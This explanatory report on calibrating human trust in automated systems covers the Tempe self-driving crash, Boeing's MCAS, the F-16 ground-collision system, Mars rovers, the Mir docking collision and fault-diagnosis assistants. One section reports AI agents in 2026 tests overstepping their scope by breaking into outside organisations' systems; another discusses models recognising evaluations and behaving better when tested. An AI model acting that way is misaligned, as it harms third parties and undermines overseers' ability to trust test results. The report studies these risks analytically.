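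According to the NTSB's timings, the operator in Tempe looked down 6 seconds before the impact, so such a warning would have come 2.5 seconds before it. To stop in time, she would have had to be braking hard about 2 seconds before the impact. That would have left her about half a second to look up, understand the scene and brake, which is too little for almost anyone, although braking late would have made the collision less severe.

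The warning would have been more useful earlier in the trip. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. A car that tracked such lapses could have alerted a supervisor or ended automated driving. It would also need to add up shorter glances, because she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, and at least 16 of those glances were too short to trigger a warning set for 3.5 seconds.

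A system can meet a legal requirement to warn drivers and still fail to keep them attentive. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated driving systems, including how well they monitored drivers. It rated eleven poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Carmakers may have improved their systems since then, and the ratings cover design features, so they don't show how many crashes better monitoring would prevent.

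### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Tempe car relied on a person to intervene, and she did not, whereas software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly undid the corrections of pilots who were trying to save the aircraft. The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed all 346 people on board, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

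The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In a few unusual situations, such as near a stall, the engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

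A review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), explains how this became dangerous:

1. MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight.
2. The pilot could raise the nose again with an electric switch. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the false reading continued.
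3. Each push moved the stabiliser by a set amount, wherever it already was. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer compensate by pulling back on the control column.

On the Lion Air flight, the first push lasted about 10 seconds and moved the stabiliser setting from 6.1 units to 3.8. A five-second correction by the pilots brought it back only to 4.7. If every round had gone the same way, each would have lowered the setting by a net 1.4 units.

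The pilots' corrections were good evidence that the sensor reading was wrong, but MCAS used them only as a signal to start again. In the theory of deference, a person's decision to stop a machine is valuable because of the information it carries.

The sensors failed for different reasons. The Lion Air aircraft's sensor was a replacement that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor and broken off its vane. Better repairs would therefore have prevented only the Lion Air crash, while comparing the readings from each aircraft's two sensors could have prevented both.

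### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The pilots could cancel MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. A different crew had done this on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, and had landed safely. The next crew never identified the problem. Their manuals and training did not mention MCAS, and they were dealing with several other alerts at once. A message that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional display.

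The House committee blamed faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing had evidence against those assumptions. Its internal records from 2012 show that one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator, and considered the result "catastrophic", according to CBS News. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, and FAA rules did not require it to.

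Investigators disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopia's final report criticised the lack of documentation on MCAS for flight crews. The NTSB called this misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every operator of the aircraft four months earlier. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB also argued the crew could have recovered by following the procedures then in place. However, regulators had required airlines only to pass on written instructions, not to train pilots to use them.

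The design would be unacceptable even if the NTSB is right that recovery was possible. If a system needs a fast and correct human response, eventually a crew will be too slow or confused to give it. The FAA took this view when it reviewed the redesign, and required that safe flight after a stabiliser system failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes high, and never so far that the pilots can't control the aircraft with the column alone. The message that the sensors disagree is now standard, and pilots train for the failure.

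### The F-16 system that takes over from pilots

Another aircraft system overrides pilots and has a good safety record. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. An Air Force engineer quoted by DefenceTalk counted 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent these crashes. It locates the aircraft by satellite navigation and compares its projected path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control and pulls up. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out on separate flights over Nevada in 2020 and survived because the software took over. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports the same kind of rescue for a trainee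 from an allied country.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because the manufacturer counted later. Counting a "save" requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, which is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious but less certain when a disoriented pilot might have recovered in time.

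AFRL also states that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths. But the 98% figure is a developer's estimate, and checking it would require a count of the crashes that still happened as well as the count of saves.

### Why one override killed people and the other saved them

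| | MCAS as first designed | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for acting | One angle-of-attack sensor | Satellite position and a terrain map |
| When it acts | Whenever the reading is high in manual flight with the flaps up | At the last instant before a crash |
| How long it acts | Again after each correction by the pilot | For one recovery, then it returns control |
| Can the pilot cancel it? | Yes, by cutting power to the stabiliser motor | Yes, with a switch on the control stick |
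| What pilots knew | Nothing in their manuals before the first crash | That the system was there and what it would do |

Mistakes by Auto GCAS are usually less dangerous than mistakes by MCAS, because an unnecessary activation takes the aircraft away from the ground for a few seconds. A mistaken MCAS activation pushed the aircraft towards the ground, shortly after take-off in both crashes. MCAS shows the need for more than one sensor, but this does not fully explain the difference between the systems, because Auto GCAS can also make mistakes if its position or map is wrong.

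Acting late matters at least as much. According to AFRL, the system starts its recovery at the last instant, and Air Combat Command's rule is that it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The delay keeps the system from interfering with pilots who fly low on purpose. It also provides some information about the pilot's condition without a camera or heart monitor.

Suppose a pilot blacks out in a dive once in 10,000 flights, and an alert pilot comes within an instant of hitting the ground once in 100,000. When an aircraft gets that close, the odds are ten to one that the pilot is unconscious. Now suppose the system acted several seconds earlier, at a height that alert pilots reach once in 100 flights. The odds would then be a hundred to one that the pilot was alert, so nearly every activation would override a pilot who didn't need help.

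Both systems had a cancel switch, but a pilot has to know which system is acting before using the switch. The Lion Air pilots had to work out which of the aircraft's many systems was causing the trouble, while an F-16 pilot who feels the aircraft pull up near the ground knows the cause at once.

On a spacecraft, software that stops a robot arm just before it hits a window could closely follow the example of Auto GCAS. But a slow rise in carbon dioxide has no comparable last moment for software to step in, because the crew's judgement may fail well before the air becomes deadly.

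### How often the same reliance ended well

Accident reports describe cases in which relying on a machine ended badly, but they rarely show how often people relied on the same machine in the same way without an accident. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Supervisors rarely watched the video of the operators, so nobody knows on how many of those trips an operator looked at a phone and arrived safely.

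Without knowing how common a behaviour is on all trips, one can't tell how much it adds to the risk of a crash. Suppose investigators study ten crashes and find a distracted operator in eight. With these same crash reports, distraction would make a crash 16 times as likely if operators were distracted on 20% of all trips, but would make no difference if they were distracted on 80%.

The Tempe investigation partly avoids this problem because it does not depend on counting crashes. The NTSB calculated from distances, speeds and braking tests that an attentive driver could have stopped. This is good evidence that distraction mattered in this crash, but it does not show how risky a distracted trip is.

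Near misses could supply some of the missing cases, but people often don't report them fully. The Lion Air crew that landed safely reported some of the faults, but not that they had cut the power to the stabiliser motor. Investigators learned what had happened on that flight because the aircraft crashed on the next one. If the crew had reported cutting the power, the airline might have grounded the aircraft.

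The record of Auto GCAS has the opposite bias, because the published totals include the pilots it saved but not its unnecessary pull-ups. Undertrust is also hard to find in accident reports. Investigators may find the cause when a pilot switches off a system that would have prevented a crash, but there is no single accident to investigate if a hospital or an airline never installs a useful system.

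### AI agents that exceeded their authorised scope

In 2026, several developers and evaluators reported that some AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks, like the babysitter in Baier's example who repaints the nursery.

In the largest incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its account in August in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

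In these incidents, as in Tempe, the testers relied on a safeguard that was weaker than they thought, in this case the separation between the test and the outside world. Unlike the Tempe car, which failed at its task, the agents were capable enough to do things that nobody had asked of them. A more capable car would probably have saved the woman's life, but making these agents more capable would not have kept them within their limits.

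In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is closer to a near miss than to an accident, because the developer found the problem before the public used the model.

Tests have an advantage over accident reports because evaluators can repeat the same task and count how often the agent misbehaves. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation with some of its safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model under the same conditions. Incident reports could not establish this difference. The test did not measure the rate in ordinary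 use, where the safeguards are on and most tasks have nothing to do with hacking.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

Counting misbehaviour in tests is informative only if the system behaves the same way outside them. Engineers can assume this of Auto GCAS, because its software makes the same calculation whether or not it is being tested. A language model can detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as an unusually tidy task or a company that does not exist, and may behave better as a result.

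Suppose that before testing, there is a 20% chance that an agent is unsound, meaning it would exceed its scope in real use. A sound agent always passes the test, while an unsound one passes only 10% of the time if it can't recognise the test. In that case, a pass lowers the chance that the agent is unsound from 20% to about 2%. A pass is weaker evidence if an unsound agent can recognise the test.

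Now suppose an unsound agent recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will then pass 82% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance that an agent is unsound only to 17%, so the evaluators learn very little from it. A failed test is still strong evidence, because an agent that misbehaves when it might be observed is unlikely to behave better when it is unobserved.

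Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can recognise tests. They showed models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time.

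That result shows that models could often recognise a test when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or behave differently when they suspect a test. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but models may also get better at spotting artificial situations. Evaluators can also monitor agents during real work, where there is no test to recognise, but someone has to read the records. Uber's supervisors seldom reviewed their videos, and a crew on the way to Mars would have little time for such checks. The crew could instead limit what an agent can do, for example by letting it read air-quality data but not operate the valves, until its record in flight justifies more access.

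## Robots and autonomous systems at work in space

Over two decades, operators of Mars rovers have given their machines more freedom as the rovers' record improved. A command takes minutes to arrive, so operators can't steer a rover live. They send a plan for one or more Martian days, known as sols, and find out afterwards how it went. They also decide how much of the plan to leave to the rover, and so how far to trust a machine that nobody can reach to repair.

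### What Mars rovers decide for themselves

Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, describe four ways in which Curiosity, which landed in 2012, can drive to a point its operators have chosen:

- **Directed:** it heads straight for the point.
- **Guarded:** it heads straight for the point but stops if its own map of the ground shows a hazard.
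- **Avoiding keep-out zones:** it steers around areas that people have marked, but doesn't look for other hazards.
- **AutoNav:** it picks its own path around both the marked areas and any hazards it finds.

A separate function, visual odometry, measures how far the rover has actually moved. The rover photographs the ground before and after each step of about a metre and compares the pictures. If the wheels have turned far enough to travel a metre but the rover has moved only 20 centimetres, it is slipping by 80% and may be digging itself into the ground.

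Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a better version of AutoNav. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), the software considers about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness. It then checks only the best few in detail for collisions, because the rover's processor is about as powerful as a home computer from the late 1990s. People still choose the destination and the general route.

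Rovers also make some scientific choices. A program called AEGIS finds rocks in a rover's pictures that match criteria set by scientists, then has the rover examine them more closely without waiting for instructions. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes an X-ray instrument that uses what it has already found in a rock to choose where to measure next. The paper calls this the first time a spacecraft on another planet has made decisions based on chemical composition.

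### Why operators left autonomy unused

Perseverance had driven itself for about 90% of its distance by October 2024, compared with only about 6% for Curiosity, according to IEEE Spectrum. Opportunity covered 45 kilometres in 14 years but drove itself for only 2.4 of them, according to *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023). Both older rovers could navigate for themselves, but people mostly did not use that ability.

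Curiosity's operators had reasons other than undertrust to limit its autonomous driving. The rover had to stop and process its pictures before each autonomous step. NASA gave its speed with AutoNav as about 20 metres an hour, compared with up to 120 expected for Perseverance. Curiosity's wheels also wore faster than planned, and it became partly stuck in sand. Its operators then chose slower driving with constant checks for slip.

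Curiosity's operators used some form of visual odometry for over 88% of the rover's driving in its first seven years, even though each measurement took 47 seconds on average. They accepted the delay because the function made driving safer. They trusted the rover to measure its own slip more often than they trusted it to choose a path, which is an example of the functional specificity that Lee and See describe.

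Caution still played a part. Curiosity first drove itself onto ground that nobody had checked on 27 August 2013, a year after landing. The week before, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Curiosity Debuts Autonomous Navigation*, it had practised inside an area that operators already considered safe. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rovers.)

AEGIS went through a similar trial. Engineers first sent it to Opportunity in December 2009, almost six years after landing, when the main mission was over and they were more willing to risk the rover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the team let AEGIS carry out more and more of the steps in planning an observation before letting it make one. Curiosity has used it routinely since 2016, and it was part of Perseverance's main mission.

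People can calibrate their trust in a machine at little risk by having it make decisions without acting on them, then comparing its choices with their own. But this doesn't test how the machine handles the results of its choices. A path planner might choose well from every position its operators put it in but do badly from the positions its own decisions would lead to.

### What Perseverance's operators leave to it

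Perseverance's operators reported that the rover "autonomously evaluated" 88% of the distance it drove in its first 562 sols. Figures in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) show that this differs from choosing its own route.

| What the rover did | Distance | Share | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose its own path around hazards | 9,963 m | 75.6% | 98 m/h |
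| Followed people's path, stopping for hazards | 126 m | 1.0% | 119 m/h |
| Followed people's path while mapping the ground | 1,505 m | 11.4% | 104 m/h |
| Followed people's path without assessing the ground | 1,579 m | 12.0% | 109 m/h |

The first three rows add up to the 88%, but the rover was free to change its path for only about 76% of the distance. Operators no longer had to give up much speed to use AutoNav, which helps explain why they used it so much. As the last column shows, it was only about 10% slower than driving without assessing the ground.

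The rover's team still increased its autonomy in stages. In a region of sand ripples called Seitah, they had the rover map the ripples first, then let it use its full navigation system on the journey back, over ground it had already crossed.

Their next decision shows that their trust in AutoNav depended on the terrain. The rover had to reach an ancient river delta, either by crossing 2.4 kilometres of dense sand ripples or by taking a route of nearly 5 kilometres over mostly easy ground. They had no statistics on how AutoNav performed in dense sand, and expected driving there without it to be four times slower. The short route would therefore take as long as 9.6 kilometres with AutoNav, so the longer route was both safer and faster. The rover covered it in 31 sols, and at one point drove 700 metres over three sols without anyone on Earth confirming its position at the start of each sol.

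Operators sometimes had good reason to override the rover's automatic stops. On sol 548 it stopped on a ripple because its slip had reached 65.5%, above the 60% limit they had set. It had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip. One wheel was already at the crest, so they raised the limit to 90% and tried again. The rover stopped again, this time because its average slip was too high. They changed the limits once more, and it got across with a peak slip of 78%.

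Stopping was the right response, because the limit was there to protect the rover. Opportunity had once dug itself into sand and been stuck for five weeks. But the operators had pictures of the wheel at the crest and years of experience with earlier rovers, which a single threshold couldn't take into account. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that maps of rocks and slopes also miss wheel slip and soft soil. It proposes adding a learned judgement of the terrain to the existing planner and keeping the geometric safety checks.

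### What operators said about planning with a rover

For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), Chan, Argueta and colleagues interviewed ten people who plan for the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers to learn how operators might pass their intentions to a more autonomous spacecraft. The interviews were about how team members work with each other. The researchers didn't measure anyone's trust in a rover, although the study's subtitle mentions "operational trust".

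One study of rover operations found that operators start without a complete goal. Scientists propose rough ideas, engineers tell them how much power and time the rover has, and the two groups negotiate a plan. About 40% of the quotations the researchers analysed concerned people who mediate between the two groups, for example by translating a scientific aim into terms an engineer can use.

Chan and colleagues suggest in their discussion that operators will trust an autonomous system more if it assesses risks accurately, explains them clearly and takes the wider mission into account. This is plausible, but their interviews didn't test it. Their finding about goals is better supported, and it matters more for how far a machine should trust its instructions. An order to photograph a rock, for example, may be a compromise between people who wanted different things. A rover that treated the order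 as a full statement of what they wanted could choose badly when conditions changed. Chan and colleagues prefer systems designed for people who work out their intentions over several rounds.

### Drives planned by a generative AI model

In December 2025, JPL let an AI model do part of the route planning that people had always done. Operators normally study images of the terrain and choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover gets its next instructions. For two drives, Anthropic's Claude models did this using orbital images and slope data. They identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and produced a continuous route with waypoints.

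NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* claims that Claude wrote the commands, while JPL's account credits it with the waypoints.

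The rover also had its own navigation system. NASA JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating different paths as it went. *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that operators use the software behind the animation to see why the rover chose a particular path. If the AI had put a waypoint behind a boulder, the digital twin might have missed the problem, but the rover could still have gone around the boulder or stopped.

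The drives are therefore good evidence that the AI, the engineers' checks and the rover worked together, but weaker evidence that the AI plans safe routes by itself. Two successes in two attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%. JPL could learn more by having the AI plan many routes that people have already planned, and counting how often an expert would reject the AI's route.

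### The collision at Mir

A rover can usually stop and wait for instructions when the right action is unclear, but a spacecraft about to dock may have only seconds to respond. Both people and machines have docked spacecraft for about 60 years. Hobbs and colleagues date the first docking to 1966, when Neil Armstrong docked Gemini 8 by hand, and the first automatic one to 1967, when two uncrewed Soviet craft joined in orbit.

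By the 1990s, Progress cargo ships normally docked with the Russian space station Mir automatically, guided by a radar system called Kurs. The equipment came from Ukraine and had become expensive, so Russian managers wanted to know whether a cosmonaut could dock the ships by remote control. On 25 June 1997, Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, tried to dock a Progress using two joysticks and video from a camera on the approaching ship.

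The radar was off because managers suspected that it had spoiled the picture in a failed test that March. Without it, Tsibliyev had to judge distance and speed from the size of Mir on his screen, where the station was hard to make out against the clouds below. His crewmates looked for the ship through the windows with a hand-held rangefinder. The ship came in too fast and hit the station, and air began to leak from the Spektr module.

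His task was hard because a distant target's apparent size changes slowly as a ship approaches. A target 30 metres across looks 1.7 degrees wide from 1,000 metres away and 1.9 degrees wide from 900. A ship closing at 3 metres a second takes about half a minute to cover those 100 metres. When the target is visibly growing, the ship may already be too close to stop in time.

Russian officials at first blamed the crew, but the managers had relied on Tsibliyev's skill as a pilot after taking away the information he needed to use it. He had also been in orbit for more than four months, so his ground training was no longer fresh. An estimate from the simulator would have overstated his ability for this test.

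The Progress carried out his commands without checking whether they made sense. Software that compared the ship's distance with its speed could have warned him or backed the ship away, but it would have needed range data from the radar, which the managers had switched off. To check a person's commands, a machine needs a source of information that doesn't depend on that person.

The crew as a whole were still trustworthy. Within minutes they cut the cables running through Spektr's hatch and sealed it, which saved the station. No automatic system on board could have done that.

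### Docking today

Progress, Soyuz and SpaceX's Crew Dragon normally dock with the International Space Station automatically, while people watch and can step in. Automatic docking still fails occasionally. In August 2019, a faulty amplifier on the station kept an uncrewed Soyuz from locking on to its docking port. The spacecraft backed away and docked at a different port three days later. The failure did no damage because the Soyuz could move to a safe distance and had time to try again.

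People had a larger role in docking Boeing's Starliner on its first crewed flight, in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. Its commander, Butch Wilmore, flew it by hand for part of the approach, and controllers on the ground restored four of the five thrusters. Starliner then docked automatically. The docking required the software, the pilot and help from Earth within minutes.

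NASA later decided not to trust the thrusters with the crew's return. Starliner flew home empty that September and landed safely under automatic control. The safe landing doesn't show that the decision was wrong. If the chance of a fatal failure had been 1 in 20, Starliner would still have landed safely 95% of the time, but that risk would have been too high for a crew that could wait for another spacecraft.

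People need to practise flying by hand to be a useful backup. The flight plan for Artemis II gave the astronauts about 70 minutes to steer their Orion capsule near the rocket's spent upper stage and judge how the capsule handles before later crews have to dock. Unlike the Mir test, the plan did not require the crew to dock.

### Robots inside the space station

Robots inside the space station have mostly had simple jobs and limited freedom. NASA's Robonaut 2, a humanoid torso that arrived in 2011, flipped switches on a test panel, wiped handrails and measured air flow. Controllers on the ground or an astronaut directed it. NASA hoped that such a robot would take over dull chores, but a robot that needs repairs can take more of a crew's time than it saves. Astronauts had to fit Robonaut 2 with legs in 2014, and electrical faults then kept it from working properly. It went back to Earth in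 2018.

Astrobee is a set of three cube-shaped flying robots that NASA launched in 2019. They can follow a flight plan without an astronaut watching, avoid obstacles, and return to a dock to recharge. They film, carry experiments and test software. The robots are slow and light, with padded corners, and can do little harm if they make a mistake, so NASA had less reason to require constant supervision than it would for a robot arm.

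The Japanese space agency, JAXA, built the camera robot Int-Ball2 to relieve astronauts of filming, which JAXA estimated took about 10% of their working time. Controllers on the ground can fly the robot and point its camera. The 10% is the most time the robot could save, rather than a measured saving, since astronauts still have to film whatever it can't reach.

Airbus built CIMON, a floating ball with a face on a screen, for the German space agency, using IBM's speech software. *Toward Designing Social Human-Robot Interactions for Deep Space Exploration* (Chen and Breazeal, 2021) notes that it can answer spoken questions, so an astronaut doesn't need a tablet or computer. In its first session on the station in 2018, Alexander Gerst asked it to play his favourite song, and it did not readily move on when he wanted it to stop. It also asked him to be nice. The exchange was harmless and funny,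 but an astronaut who sees a machine misunderstand "stop" while playing music has a reason to doubt it during important tasks.

A short demonstration can't show whether a crew would come to like or resent such a companion over two years. Chen and Breazeal write that researchers barely know how far findings about social robots on Earth apply in deep space. They also worry that a robot that monitors the crew's sleep and mood to help them might reduce their privacy and their trust in it.

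### How space agencies decide what to trust

Under NASA's human-rating requirements, a spacecraft that carries the agency's astronauts must let the crew steer by hand, except during the climb through the atmosphere if the vehicle has too little structural or thermal margin for manual control to help. The crew must also be able to override the software when doing so would not directly cause a catastrophe. The requirements don't establish when the crew should take control.

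Hobbs and colleagues propose a way to judge whether people are ready to trust an autonomous system. Engineers already rate the maturity of space technology on a scale from 1 to 9. The proposal uses one such scale for technical readiness and another for trust. The table summarises the trust scale, using software that docks one satellite with another as an example.

| Trust level | Who has to accept the system | Docking example |
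|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The designer | The method seems reasonable and works as expected in simulation |
| 3–4 | A tester | It passes simulated tests, including conditions likely to cause errors |
| 5–7 | An operator | It works on a ground test rig, then on flight hardware, then for planned tasks in orbit |
| 8 | An operator, in varied conditions | It docks from many starting positions and does related tasks |
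| 9 | The whole community of operators | Operators ask for it |

Rating operators' trust and the software's readiness on separate scales shows when trust is miscalibrated. If trust is at level 8 but readiness is at level 4, operators are overconfident, and more demonstrations designed to reassure them would make the problem worse. The reverse means that a good system is going unused.

The paper also describes how to build evidence safely. Two real satellites can practise docking while 50 kilometres apart, using software that treats them as 1 kilometre apart. Later, the approaching satellite works out each phase of the docking and waits for permission before carrying it out.

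The top trust level, level 9, may be too demanding because it requires universal acceptance. Some participants in Guo and Yang's drone study distrusted the system whatever it did. If one operator in ten were like them, a community of 20 would have only about a 12% chance of containing no such person. A reliable system could then stay at level 8 for reasons unrelated to its quality. The scale also leaves out the machine's trust in its operators. A docking system could reach level 9 even if no one had tested how it responds to commands from an exhausted or confused operator.

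A scale like this depends on good records. Jones, Stafford and colleagues report in *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy* that US space agencies face barriers to sharing information about anomalies, events in which a spacecraft behaved unexpectedly. As a result, one agency could trust software that had already failed for another. The paper recommends better records, closer contact between developers and operators, and a safe environment for testing.

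### Whether people should always be able to override

The main argument for keeping an override is that designers can't foresee everything. In 1969, Apollo 11's computer was guiding the lunar lander towards a crater strewn with boulders, and Armstrong took over and flew to a clearer spot. The computer was working as designed, but it had no way to detect the boulders. An override is useful even if nobody ever needs it, because people may be more willing to use a system they know they can stop.

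The argument against requiring human control is that some events happen too fast for people to respond. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a landing on Mars is over in less time than a signal takes to reach Earth, so the lander must land on its own. Perseverance compared pictures of the ground with a stored map as it descended, and landed within 5 metres of its target. A crew on board would not face the signal delay, but would still have little time to find a better landing spot. Failures during launch can happen even faster. When a Soyuz rocket broke up in October 2018, an automatic system pulled the capsule away, and both people on board survived.

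A hypothetical example shows how the balance depends on time. Suppose an automatic system fails dangerously in 10 out of 1,000 operations. In another 10, the crew takes over although nothing is wrong, and one in 20 of these takeovers ends in disaster.

- With several minutes to respond, the crew might correct 9 of the 10 failures. The override prevents 9 disasters and causes 0.5.
- With one second to respond, the crew might correct 1 failure in 100. The override prevents 0.1 disasters and causes 0.5.

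Removing the override is better in the second case only if the estimates are right. Engineers can usually estimate how fast people react more accurately than how often new software will fail. If the software failed in 100 operations out of 1,000 instead of 10, the override would prevent one disaster and be worth keeping even if people had only a second to respond.

It also helps to separate stopping a machine from flying it. At Mir, taking control meant steering a ship using a poor picture, while ordering it to back away would have been much easier for the pilot. A docking system could let anyone order a retreat at any time, but require confirmation before giving someone manual control of the thrusters. This doesn't work for a landing, because a lander can't safely stop halfway down. Its crew would need a second way to land or a way to climb back to orbit.

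### How far the record applies to a crew on Mars

No crewed spacecraft has flown often enough to show that its automatic systems are extremely reliable. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 flights, engineers would need about 3,000 flights without a failure. There have been only a few hundred crewed spaceflights, in many different vehicles. Tests and simulations can add evidence, but only about the failures that somebody thought to include.

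The rovers have a longer record, but they drive slowly and can stop safely almost anywhere. Of Curiosity's first 738 drives, its protective software cut short or prevented 116, and the rover still covered 91.7% of the distance its operators had planned. A life-support system can't stop that often. Most of the published figures come from the laboratory that built and operates the rovers. The laboratory has the best data but also an interest in presenting its machines well.

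The evidence from space also comes from an unusual group of people. Astronauts pass a demanding selection and train for years, and many have been test pilots, so they may notice a machine's errors sooner than most people would. Some may also be overconfident that they can do better by hand. Because there are so few astronauts, one commander's opinion of a robot can decide how much a whole crew uses it.

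The biggest difference for a Mars crew is that they would have to do much of the supervision that ground controllers now do for machines in orbit. Suppose a camera robot saves an astronaut an hour of filming but needs 40 minutes of attention from someone who can fly it live. On the space station, a controller on Earth supplies those 40 minutes, so the crew gains the full hour. On Mars, a crew member would have to supply them, and the crew would gain only 20 minutes.

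## Simulated space missions and spaceflight tasks in the laboratory

NASA runs analog missions to find out how well a small crew could take over mission control's work. In these missions, volunteers live in isolation on Earth under mission rules. One site is the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. In HERA's sixth campaign, described by Marquez, Shelat and colleagues (2023), four crews of four spent 45 days each in the habitat. The crew members had backgrounds similar to astronauts'.

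Researchers can cause a fault in HERA's simulated life-support system and watch how the crew responds. Causing such a fault in orbit would be dangerous. They also run the same kinds of task in ordinary laboratories, where testing costs less but participants are not isolated.

### The work a crew would take over

*Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) reports on a 2018 meeting at which NASA brought together 59 people from its own centres, the US military, universities and industry to discuss how software could help a crew deal with faults. The meeting focused on cases where a critical system starts behaving strangely and nobody knows how serious the problem is, so the crew must start troubleshooting at once. These faults fall between two easier kinds: emergencies such as a fire, for which the crew has rehearsed its response, and slow problems, which it can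 leave for Earth to solve.

Handling a fault has five steps: noticing it, diagnosing it, developing a solution, carrying the solution out and checking it, and recording what happened. In 2019, software helped with individual steps and could solve only problems similar to earlier ones, so people had to do the rest. Language models have since reduced this limit because they can suggest causes for unfamiliar faults, but a crew would still have to judge whether a suggestion was right.

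Wu and Vera also reject the idea of a "mission control in a box". A spacecraft could probably carry only some of mission control's capabilities, and the crew would have to work with the software much as it now works with people on the ground. NASA treats this as a risk of inadequate human-systems integration: the crew, the spacecraft and its software may not work well together even if each works well alone. *Space Human Factors Research*, a 2025 overview, reports that NASA funded seven projects on more autonomous crews over seven years. Two developed and tested Daphne, an assistant for diagnosing faults, and Playbook, a scheduling tool.

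### Daphne in the laboratory

The virtual assistant Daphne helps a crew deal with faults in the life-support system. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which receives a live stream of sensor readings and stores several hundred linked facts about the system's components, their possible faults and the procedures for fixing them. If carbon dioxide rises above its normal range, for example, Daphne alerts the crew, suggests possible causes and displays the relevant procedure.

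*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the assistant in a virtual model of HERA. The 12 participants had studied science or engineering and were about 25 years old on average. Each tried to resolve five faults with Daphne-AT in one session and five without it in another.

| Average per session | With Daphne | Without Daphne |
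|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved (of 5) | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Situation awareness score | 5.2 | 4.4 |

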